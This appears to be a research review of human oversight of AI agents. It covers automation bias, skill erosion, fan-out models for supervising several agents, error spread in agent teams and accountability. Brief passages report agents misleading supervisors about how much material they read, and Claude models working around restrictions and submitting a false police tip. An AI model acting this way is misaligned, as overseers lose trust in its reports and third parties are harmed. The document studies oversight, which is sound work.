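|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
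| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop paying attention. The evidence on attention is fairly strong. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, although they did not open significantly more of the applicants' information.

The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The one-percentage-point gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a 10-point scale that accounted for the recruiters' confidence. Recruiters with the weaker AI did about 0.2 points better, a difference right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

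Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures, that the recruiters intervened too much. The better AI was right 85% of the time, but the recruiters using it overruled it in about a quarter of cases and were right 11 percentage points less often. They must therefore have rejected more right recommendations than wrong ones. Even recruiters whose AI was always right rejected 15% of its advice, although they had read that it was correct more than 99% of the time.

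Both readings can be true, since a recruiter who spends 19 seconds on an application can be inattentive and still overrule the AI on a hunch. But they have different implications for a company. Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, in which a better AI can lead to worse decisions, assumes that a person who makes an effort always gets the right answer, whereas recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time. If people are wrong that often even when they work carefully, a company gains little by choosing a weaker AI to keep its staff alert.

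Collins also objects that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than their accuracy. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". This wording might have changed their behaviour as much as the numbers did. Collins also quotes a popular book in which Ethan Mollick claims that recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with no AI. The results don't support that claim. Recruiters with the better AI were about two points more accurate than those without AI, though the difference could be due to chance.

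The other experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether people correct an AI that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran it at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train AIs to predict who would do well. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair, as if hiring or lending. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed.

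About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a discriminatory AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told those with an AI which one they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no detectable difference. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and followed neither very closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

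Even so, the AI changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI they favoured men. The fair AI did not remove their bias based on nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. That fits how little the professionals followed the AI. But a small influence in the same direction over many decisions is enough to cause discrimination, so a company can't assume its staff are correcting a biased AI just because they often overrule it.

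The professionals may also have noticed the bias and gone along with it. The discriminatory AIs were more accurate in testing (about 91%, against 85% for the fair ones), and the professionals' pay depended on performance. The 13 who were interviewed afterwards tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly to protect people's fundamental rights. This experiment suggests that human overseers offer little protection against discrimination unless they have a reason to resist it, though choosing between anonymous profiles online is very different from a real hiring process.

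### Whether supervising erodes the skill it needs

Bainbridge's irony could affect experienced workers, who may lose a skill they no longer practise, and beginners, who may never acquire it. The best-known evidence on experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

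Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had become used to such a tool performed without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes their study as the only direct evidence its search found on whether clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

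The fall is unlikely to be chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. But they did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and they compared only two short periods in one country. Patients may have differed between the periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. Comparing the doctors with colleagues who never used the tool would have helped rule out these explanations. Three months is also too short to show whether the fall would continue, or whether the doctors would recover after a few weeks without AI.

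Beginners may respond differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with such a tool did better in later examinations than those who had trained without one. The tool may teach trainees what to look for by pointing out growths they have overlooked. This study was also observational and covered only six doctors, so one talented trainee could have changed the result.

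*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior developers worked on two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used. It focused on finding bugs, reading code and understanding concepts, the skills the researchers considered most important for overseeing AI-written code.

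The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The largest gap was on questions about finding bugs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Developers who worked by hand ran into more errors, and the researchers suspect that solving these errors themselves taught them how to debug.

The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study, also published how the scores varied with the way people used the assistant:

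| How developers used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix bugs | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
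| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

Developers who asked for explanations scored about as well as those without AI, and the two who questioned finished code scored higher. This is weak evidence that employees can keep learning if they use AI in the right way, because the groups are tiny and the developers chose how to use the assistant. Those who were curious about Trio, or already understood related ideas, may have asked better questions and may have scored well however they used the assistant.

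The difference between the two main groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned people at random. With 26 developers in each group, some imbalance was still likely. Six of the developers who coded by hand got full marks on a preliminary test of related knowledge, compared with three in the AI group, although the AI group was faster on a warm-up task. The quiz also came straight after the work, so it measured what people learned in about half an hour with an unfamiliar tool. It can't show whether the gap would last, or whether developers lose skills they already have.

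*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews other experiments, which had mixed results. In a set of trials with 1,222 people, AI improved immediate performance but reduced later performance without it by about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The harm was mostly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. But in a trial with 211 people, those who had been given an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In both cases, people again chose how to use the AI.

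*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment that is more directly relevant to review, because it tested whether 55 programming students remembered the code they had submitted. Students with AI produced better code, scoring 89% compared with 69% for those without it. But immediately afterwards, only 48% of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the others. People can forget the exact wording of code they understand, but the result fits what the developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues about knowing an agent's code less well than their own.

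None of these studies tracked people over months of supervising agents, so it is still unknown whether that work erodes their skill. If it does, experience in supervising may not make up for the loss. In the experiment with hidden defects, people who were more skilled at Python did better, but people who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely delegated.

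## What happens when one person supervises many agents

In the experiment with hidden defects, each person reviewed one coding agent at a time and still missed most of the silent defects. Employees who run several agents also have to divide their attention among them. Robotics researchers have studied this problem since the early 2000s. They use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can supervise effectively.

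### The fan-out formula

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to spend with it to keep it on course. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, set out the standard formula:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

Suppose an AI agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. While it works alone, the supervisor has time to attend to five other agents, so the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is 20 / 4 + 1 = 6.

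This is a best case. It assumes that agents need help one at a time, that the supervisor responds immediately and that they always turn to the right agent. In practice, an agent may have to wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, needs a moment to remember what this one was doing, or hasn't noticed the problem. A revised formula adds this waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

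With 4 minutes of waiting per interaction, the fan-out falls to 20 / (4 + 4) + 1 = 3.5.

If agents need help at irregular times, they will sometimes have to wait, even if the supervisor is perfectly alert. The table shows the predictions of a standard queueing model in which agents work for an average of 20 minutes between interactions and each interaction takes an average of 4 minutes, with both times varying randomly.

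| Agents | Share of the supervisor's time in use | Average wait for attention | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.7 minutes | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 minutes | 4.6 |
| 10 | 98% | 16.7 minutes | 4.9 |

If requests came on a perfect schedule, a person supervising six agents would have five working at any moment. When requests are irregular, only four of the six are working, and even with ten agents the number working is just under five. A supervisor with ten agents has almost no time left to look into anything unexpected.

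Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, used a simulation of one person controlling several drones to estimate the effect of waiting. Accounting for waiting cut the predicted number of drones one person could control by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation and didn't realise a drone needed them. In a highly automated system where the operator only handled exceptions, the number still fell by 36%. Applied to the six agents above, these reductions would leave about two agents and just under four, respectively.

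*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) adds the supervisor's trust to the model by splitting neglect time into how long a robot can work alone and how long the supervisor thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the supervisor's estimate gets less accurate. In the paper's experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. As a rough illustration using the original formula, a supervisor who checks every 8 minutes on an agent that can work alone for 20 minutes has a fan-out of 8 / 4 + 1 = 3 instead of 20 / 4 + 1 = 6.

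A high fan-out doesn't guarantee good results, because these formulas measure how many machines a person can keep going, not how well the group performs. Nehme and Cummings describe later work that looks for the team size with the lowest combined cost of missed targets and running the drones. A company would similarly have to count the cost of errors and delays as well as the cost of the agents.

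### Where the comparison with robots fails

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) tested their formula with simulated robots that searched for targets among obstacles. In the simplest version, a robot stopped when it hit an obstacle, and any moving robot was getting closer to its goal, so the operator could see which robots needed help. By contrast, an AI agent that has misunderstood its task may keep working and then report that it has finished, so nothing on the screen shows that its neglect time has ended.

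Users in Olsen and Wood's study tended to step in too early. They redirected robots that weren't yet stuck, and gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with harder ones. With AI agents, stepping in too late may be the worse mistake, because a supervisor has little reason to step in when the result looks plausible.

The time a person spends on each machine also differs. Olsen and Wood divide interaction into choosing which robot to attend to, remembering its situation, solving its problem and giving it a command. The supervisor of an AI agent also has to check its finished work, and an agent that works alone for longer usually produces more to check. If s is the time it takes to pick up the thread and v is the checking time for each minute of the agent's work, then

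fan-out = NT / (s + v × NT) + 1.

If s is 2 minutes and v is 0.1, the fan-out is 6 when agents work alone for 20 minutes, 8.5 when they work alone for an hour and 10.2 when they work alone for four hours. It stays below 11 however long they work alone, so one person can't supervise ever more agents unless checking also gets faster.

A person who checked everything the agents produced could supervise far fewer of them. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Even the slowest agent and the fastest reader in those ranges give a v of 3.5, which limits the fan-out to about 1.3. The true limit is probably higher, because agents also spend time running tests and reading files. But someone who supervises five busy coding agents is almost certainly not reading all of their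 code.

In other ways, office agents are easier to supervise than drones. A drone that waits for instructions may miss its target, whereas an agent that waits for approval to make a payment usually causes only a delay. This advantage depends on having a human in the loop, because an agent with a human on the loop keeps acting while the supervisor is busy elsewhere.

### Developers with several coding agents

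In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced programmers in their own organisation, mostly researchers and research interns, about how they supervise several agents. Eight usually ran three coding-agent sessions at once. The most each had run at once was generally between three and eight, though one also described giving small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

All 14 said that coordinating the agents took effort. They often overlooked an agent that had hit an error or was waiting for an answer, and sometimes discovered much later that it had been stuck. Eleven divided the work so that agents would not change the same code. One found that sorting out conflicts between agents took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

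The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool that runs alongside a developer's coding software. It suggests which tasks can run at the same time, keeps a record of each session and shows which agents have finished or need help. They tested it in August 2026 with 16 developers from the same company, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer had up to 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the tool, and up to 20 minutes for six others without it. The researchers varied whether developers used the tool first or second, and which project they used it on.

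| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents, 1 to 7 | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help, 1 to 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control, 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents, 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 |

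Developers completed 63% more tickets per minute, ran about one more agent at their peak, and found it much easier to keep track of the agents. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in control.

The 63% gain is in completed tickets, which may not all be correct. The researchers compared screen recordings with the code to confirm that each completed ticket corresponded to a real change. But they didn't ask developers to review the code or measure how well developers could tell correct work from incorrect work. The additional tickets may therefore have had a higher, lower or similar defect rate. When asked which setup made it easier to verify the agents' work, nine developers saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose working without it.

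Some comments suggest that the tool may even have discouraged checking. One developer noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" instead of asking questions and inspecting the work. Others said that tracking agents by hand had forced them to remind themselves what each one was doing, so the tool may have removed effort that had helped them understand the work. This would fit the earlier finding that students remember less of the code they submit when an AI helps write it, but the evidence here is only a few interviews.

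The study can't separate the effect of the dashboard from that of the planning feature, which used an AI model to find dependencies between tasks. Twenty minutes is also too short for people to forget much of what an agent was doing. Because developers chose how many agents to run, the results don't show how adding another agent affects quality.

### Fatigue from overseeing AI

Oversight may also wear people out. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. It defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Among workers who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*). The rate was 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and around 9% among managers and leaders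 (ITPro, *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*).

Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of those without it.

The "high oversight" group may not have supervised more agents. ITPro describes oversight as directly supervising AI agents, but Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text from a language model, as opposed to having an agent complete administrative tasks. By that standard, someone who carefully checks one chatbot's reports could have a higher-oversight job than someone with ten agents doing routine paperwork.

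The survey's productivity results are also weak evidence of how many agents one person can supervise, because the survey counted tools rather than agents. Workers reported being more productive with a second AI tool and slightly more so with a third, but less productive with four or more. One coding tool can run ten agents, while four tools might be a chatbot, a transcription service, an image generator and a search assistant.

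Everyone answered the survey once and rated their own fatigue and productivity. Oversight may have tired them, but people in demanding jobs may also be more likely to have to supervise AI and to try many tools. Workers with brain fry reported making more errors, but the survey didn't check their work. The link between oversight and fatigue is plausible enough for employers to take seriously, but they can't use it to set a limit on the number of agents. Some uses of AI may reduce burnout, since workers who used it to replace routine tasks reported less of it.

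### How errors spread within an agent team

When several agents share a task, an error may pass through several of them before a person sees the result. Yu, Lu and colleagues measured this by planting errors in six kinds of agent team (*From Local Errors to System Failures*, 2026). In some teams the agents worked in sequence, and in others they voted, debated or reported to a leader. The teams used three language models from the Qwen family to answer questions that required combining facts from several documents.

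When the researchers put an error in material that all agents received, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received the error. Suppose a team of invoice agents works from an outdated price list. The agent that matches invoices and the agent that checks the matches will both use the wrong price, so their agreement is no evidence that the payment is right. If only the first agent misreads a price, the second could notice the mistake.

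The largest of the three models was the most accurate without planted errors, but its teams' accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when every agent received an error. The size of the drop also depended on how the agents communicated. With one of the models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a team where agents shared messages widely, but only from 34% to 28% in a team that worked through rounds of feedback.

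Errors that spread are also hard to trace. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent in a team and tried to identify it. Choosing the agent whose work had changed most was right 43% of the time, compared with 77% for a method that allowed for problems inherited from earlier agents. The test was exploratory, but it suggests that a supervisor who corrects the agent with the worst-looking output will often correct the wrong one.

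*From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses an equation like those for the spread of disease:

s(t + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t).

Here s(t) lists how far an error has reached each agent at step t, and A shows which agents receive messages from which others. The number β is how readily an agent adopts an error, and δ is how quickly errors disappear. The identity matrix, I, carries each agent's existing error forward. A small error grows if β × ρ(A) is greater than δ, where ρ(A), the spectral radius of A, measures how connected the team is. If all n agents message one another, ρ(A) is n − 1. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, an error would fade in a fully connected team of three (0.2 is less than 0.3) but spread in a team of five (0.4 is more than 0.3).

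In the paper's experiments, errors spread fastest in highly connected teams and in those that communicated through a central hub, and more slowly in decentralised ones. This seems to conflict with *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which found that a central coordinator limits errors. Both findings can be true, because a coordinator may stop an error if it checks each agent's work, but sends the error to everyone if it only passes the work on.

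Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four types of team across 260 configurations, with the same computing budget for each. Their "error amplification" score was 17.2 for teams whose agents worked independently and 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator, compared with 1 for a single agent. The score comes from records of the agents' work, not from final results. Independent teams succeeded at 37% of tasks and single agents at 46.6%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. The score also didn't predict performance once the researchers accounted for other differences between teams.

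The type of task mattered more. Central coordination raised performance by 81% on financial analysis, which agents could split into separate parts. On a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones, independent agents did 70% worse than a single agent. Averaged over all tasks and team types, teams and single agents performed almost equally. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task's problems. These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may coordinate better. But the findings are a reason to test whether a task needs a team before asking someone to supervise one.

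Agreement among agents can also mislead their supervisor. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that larger models give more persuasive reasons and so defer to one another more. It reports that larger models agreed almost completely and corrected hardly any errors, while smaller models stayed more independent.

Like agreement among agents, a team's summary of its work may be unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared 600 runs in which an agent had to delegate part of a document review to other agents with 600 in which it had to work alone. Delegating increased the share of the material that the agents read, but when they had not read everything, their reports still tended to be misleading about how much they had read. A supervisor who reads only the final report could therefore get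 a more thorough review without knowing what the agents had skipped.

Teamwork can also help correct errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one scientist directing a team of agents at an X-ray facility over three sessions, with more than 50 hours of active work. One agent ran the instrument, another analysed the data and a third chose where to measure next. Between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, and about half of all decisions drew on another participant's input. The participants include the scientist, so these figures don't measure how often the agents corrected one another without human help.

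The figures don't show whether the team caught most of its errors, because they exclude errors that nobody noticed. They also count every correction equally, even though one that saves a day of measurements can matter more than ten that fix file names. Luthra and colleagues relied on AI models to identify corrections in the transcripts, although people and other models checked samples.

### An economic model of team size

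Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, asks how many agents a company should put in a team when it can't directly see each agent's effort and has only a noisy measure of the team's combined performance. Ray assumes this noise grows faster than the team does. Each extra agent adds output but also makes it harder to judge how well the team is working.

If the noise grows in proportion to n^γ, where n is the number of agents and γ is greater than 1, the best team size is

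n = (1 / ((γ − 1)K))^(1/γ).

K is larger when performance is harder to measure, when effort is more burdensome for the agents and when they are more averse to risk. For γ = 2, the formula simplifies to n = 1 / √K. If K is 1/36, the company should use six agents. If the variance of the noise quadruples, K rises to 1/9 and the best number of agents falls to three.

Ray then adds a supervisor who can reduce the noise by spending more on monitoring. For a given reward, the supervisor monitors more as the team grows. With γ = 2, doubling the number of agents doubles the monitoring. With γ = 3, it multiplies the monitoring by about 2.8, so each agent needs more of the supervisor's attention than before.

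The practical suggestion is to give each supervisor fewer agents when results are harder to measure. One person might supervise many agents that convert files into a standard format, because software can check every result, but only a few that negotiate with suppliers. This is similar to the earlier argument that the need to check AI work can limit how much of it a company can use.

But the model can't be used to find the right number for an office. Its agents are self-interested, dislike risk and work harder for higher rewards, whereas a company doesn't normally pay its AI agents wages. Its supervisor may also be an AI, so the model leaves out human fatigue and forgetting. In the model, monitoring makes the measure of performance more precise but doesn't correct any mistakes. Ray also assumes rather than measures how quickly the noise grows, which largely determines how fast the monitoring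 burden rises.

### When nobody notices for weeks

An error that no one notices can go on causing harm. For a repeated task, the expected number of wrong actions before anyone discovers the problem is

number of agents × actions per agent per day × error rate × days until discovery.

Suppose five agents each pay 40 invoices a day and get 1% of them wrong. Together they make two wrong payments a day. If the company discovers the problem after one day, it has two payments to recover, but after 60 days it has 120. Doubling the number of agents would double both figures, and if each agent then got less attention, the company would also take longer to discover the problem.

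Even AI developers can be slow to notice what their agents have done. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

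In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so the harm seems to have been small, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). In fan-out terms, the delay was waiting time caused by lost awareness, except that the agent didn't wait for help before acting. The case shows that a serious-looking action can go unreported for far longer than the minutes or hours that fan-out models cover, but it doesn't show that the delay was caused by too many agents per person.

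*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs, so they need to assess what the agents do while the agents are running. Doing so might have stopped the false tip before it reached the police. But watching agents work takes more attention than reviewing a few results, so it gets harder with each agent a person supervises.

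### The experiment that is missing

No study seems to have varied how many AI agents a person supervises and counted the errors that person misses, at least among preprints posted since June 2025. The closest studies each cover part of the question:

| Study | Number of agents or robots | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | One coding agent per person | Planted defects that people missed |
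| Cummings and Mitchell | Several simulated drones | Predicted capacity, including waiting |
| Long and colleagues | As many coding agents as each developer chose | Completed tickets and self-rated control |
| Yu and colleagues | Agent teams with no human reviewer | Effect of planted errors on the final answer |
| Luthra and colleagues | One agent team | Errors that someone corrected |

In a direct test, researchers could randomly assign people to supervise one, three or six agents on similar tasks, with defects hidden in some of the work. They would count how many defects each person fixed and how much correct work each person spoiled. They would also need to run the agents without a supervisor to measure how much supervision improved accuracy.

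Until someone runs such a test, a company can estimate how much it could lose. Suppose each agent produces 10 outputs a day, 10% of them wrong, and a supervisor overseeing one agent corrects 40% of the errors. The table excludes correct outputs that the supervisor makes wrong.

| Agents | Share of errors repaired | Outputs per day | Errors left per day | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10 | 0.6 | 6% |
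| 3 | 40% | 30 | 1.8 | 6% |
| 3 | 10% | 30 | 2.7 | 9% |

If the agents work on separate tasks, dividing the supervisor's attention can't raise the final error rate above the agents' own 10%. Distraction could therefore raise the final error rate from 6% to at most 10% for a supervisor who normally catches 40% of errors, and from 1% to at most 10% for one who catches 90%. This means that giving each reviewer more agents could increase errors most at companies with the most effective reviewers.

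## Whether delegating tasks but not authority preserves accountability

A supervisor who oversees too many agents can miss most of their errors and still approve every result. Many companies and management writers still regard that approval as essential. They hold that a company preserves accountability if it delegates tasks but not authority. For example, an agent may read the invoices and prepare the payments, as long as a person decides whether to pay and answers for the decision.

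### The claim at its strongest

Fuller's *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (2026) advises companies to manage agents more like employees than like new technology, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, and to keep humans responsible for oversight and risk. In Rogelberg's *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026), Matthew Kropp of the consultancy BCG argues that an AI can't be accountable because nobody can fire it or give it a performance review, so a person has to be.

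The best argument for the claim is that companies already work this way with people. A finance director signs accounts that other people prepared. She can ask for the evidence and refuse to sign, and she may lose her job if the accounts are false. If she can answer for a junior accountant's work, she can presumably answer for an agent's. The experiment with AI interviewers is also encouraging, because the recruitment firm got good results when it delegated the interviews and left the hiring decisions to people.

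The director's signature is worth something because she has the right to refuse, has the means to judge the work and bears the consequences of a mistake. A company can keep some of these and lose the others:

| Arrangement | Right to refuse | Means to judge | Bears the consequences | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager compares each invoice with its order | Yes | Yes | Yes | The manager stops the errors they can recognise |
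| A manager approves 400 payments in an hour | Yes | No | Yes | Errors get through and the manager takes the blame |
| A manager has time to check, but the company blames "the AI" for mistakes | Yes | Yes | No | The manager has less reason to check |
| An analyst sees the evidence but can't stop a payment | No | Yes | Yes | The analyst takes the blame for other people's decisions |

The manager with 400 payments has followed the advice to delegate tasks but not authority, but still can't tell a good payment from a bad one with only nine seconds for each.

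### Formal and real authority

In "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained how a person can keep the right to make a decision but lose control of it. They distinguished formal authority, the recognised right to make or approve a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and tends to belong to whoever holds the information.

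In their model, a boss has to choose among several projects, some of which would be disastrous. A boss who hasn't studied them can't risk picking one. If a subordinate has studied them and wants roughly what the boss wants, the boss does best to accept the subordinate's recommendation. The boss could still refuse it, but the subordinate in effect decides.

An agent can acquire real authority over invoices in the same way. It chooses which documents to open, settles any ambiguity and presents a payment for approval with a short justification. The manager sees only what the agent retrieved. The manager would have to repeat part of the work to have good grounds for disagreeing, and with a few hundred payments waiting, it is reasonable to click "approve".

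Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted this model to ask whether a company should give the final decision to an employee or an AI. Their main argument for the employee is that people have more reason to investigate a case if they can act on what they find.

In the model, the company gets B from its own favourite option and αB from the employee's favourite, while the employee gets b from their own favourite and βb from the company's. Both α and β are at most 1, and higher values mean the two sides' interests are closer. The AI discovers what every option is worth with probability E, and it always recommends the company's favourite. The employee makes the same discovery with probability e, and a higher e takes more effort, g(e).

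Whoever has the final decision picks their favourite if they know what the options are worth, and otherwise accepts the other's recommendation. If neither knows, nothing happens. The company can therefore expect:

- employee decides: eαB + (1 − e)EB
- AI decides: EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The employee makes an effort up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

- employee decides: g′(e) = (1 − Eβ)b
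- AI decides: g′(e) = (1 − E)b.

Employees work at least as hard when they make the final decision as when the AI does. If the AI decides, an employee's research matters only when the AI has found nothing. An employee who makes the decision can also use that research to replace the AI's choice with one they prefer.

For an illustration, let B be 100, b be 1, α be 0.8, β be 0.5 and the cost of effort be e²/2. (The simplified rule that Athey and colleagues give for choosing between the employee and the AI has a ratio upside down, so these figures come directly from the payoffs above.)

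| AI's chance of knowing | Employee's chance, if the employee decides | Employee's chance, if the AI decides | Company's payoff, if the employee decides | Company's payoff, if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 80 | 80 |
| 30% | 85% | 70% | 72.5 | 69.2 |
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 74 | 72.8 |
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 80 | 83.2 |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 90 | 100 |

The company does better to leave the decision with the employee until the AI's chance of knowing reaches two-thirds, and to give it to the AI above that. A mediocre AI is worse than none in this example, because the employee relies on it and investigates less. Athey and colleagues conclude that a company might even prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or one biased towards options the employee dislikes, so that the employee keeps working.

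This supports the claim that leaving the decision with a person is useful, but the motivation comes from the conflict of interest between the employee and the company. If the employee wants exactly what the company wants, β is 1, the two effort conditions become identical, and the right to decide adds no motivation. A manager who approves invoices is close to this case, since they probably have no favourite among the payments and want the correct ones to go through.

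The same equations show that the employee loses real authority as the AI becomes more likely to know the answer, even though the employee keeps the final say in every case. When β is 1 and the AI knows the answer 80% of the time, the employee makes their own informed choice in 20% of cases and follows the AI's recommendation in 64%. In the remaining 16%, neither knows the answer and nothing happens. If the AI knows the answer 95% of the time, the employee makes an informed choice in 5% of cases and follows the AI in 90%.

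The model isn't based on data, and in its main version the AI either gives the right answer or gives none. It therefore never makes a confident but wrong recommendation, which is the error reviewers most need to catch. The model also leaves out punishment for mistakes, so it can't show whether the threat of blame makes people check more. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time on each application when they had a better AI, which is consistent with the model's prediction about effort. But all of them had authority over the final decision, so the experiment didn't test whether that authority made them work harder.

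### When the agent becomes an "employee"

Some companies give agents names and job titles. In 2024, the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human workers, though it withdrew part of the plan after criticism. *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a July 2026 paper by Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues from BCG, tests how such labels affect the people who review an agent's work.

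*Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, by Krass, describes a survey of 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of those surveyed, 31% said they already framed AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisational charts. The experiment that followed produced 813 reliable responses.

Participants had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. For example, a budget document claimed that a contract would reduce costs, although the attached spreadsheet showed them rising, and an advertisement for an entry-level job asked for more than ten years' experience (State of Brand, *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust*, 2026). Everyone in the same field reviewed identical documents, but the researchers randomly varied the supposed author. Some managers read that an AI tool had produced the work, and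 others that it came from a direct report, either an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human called Alex (Dunham, *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, 2026).

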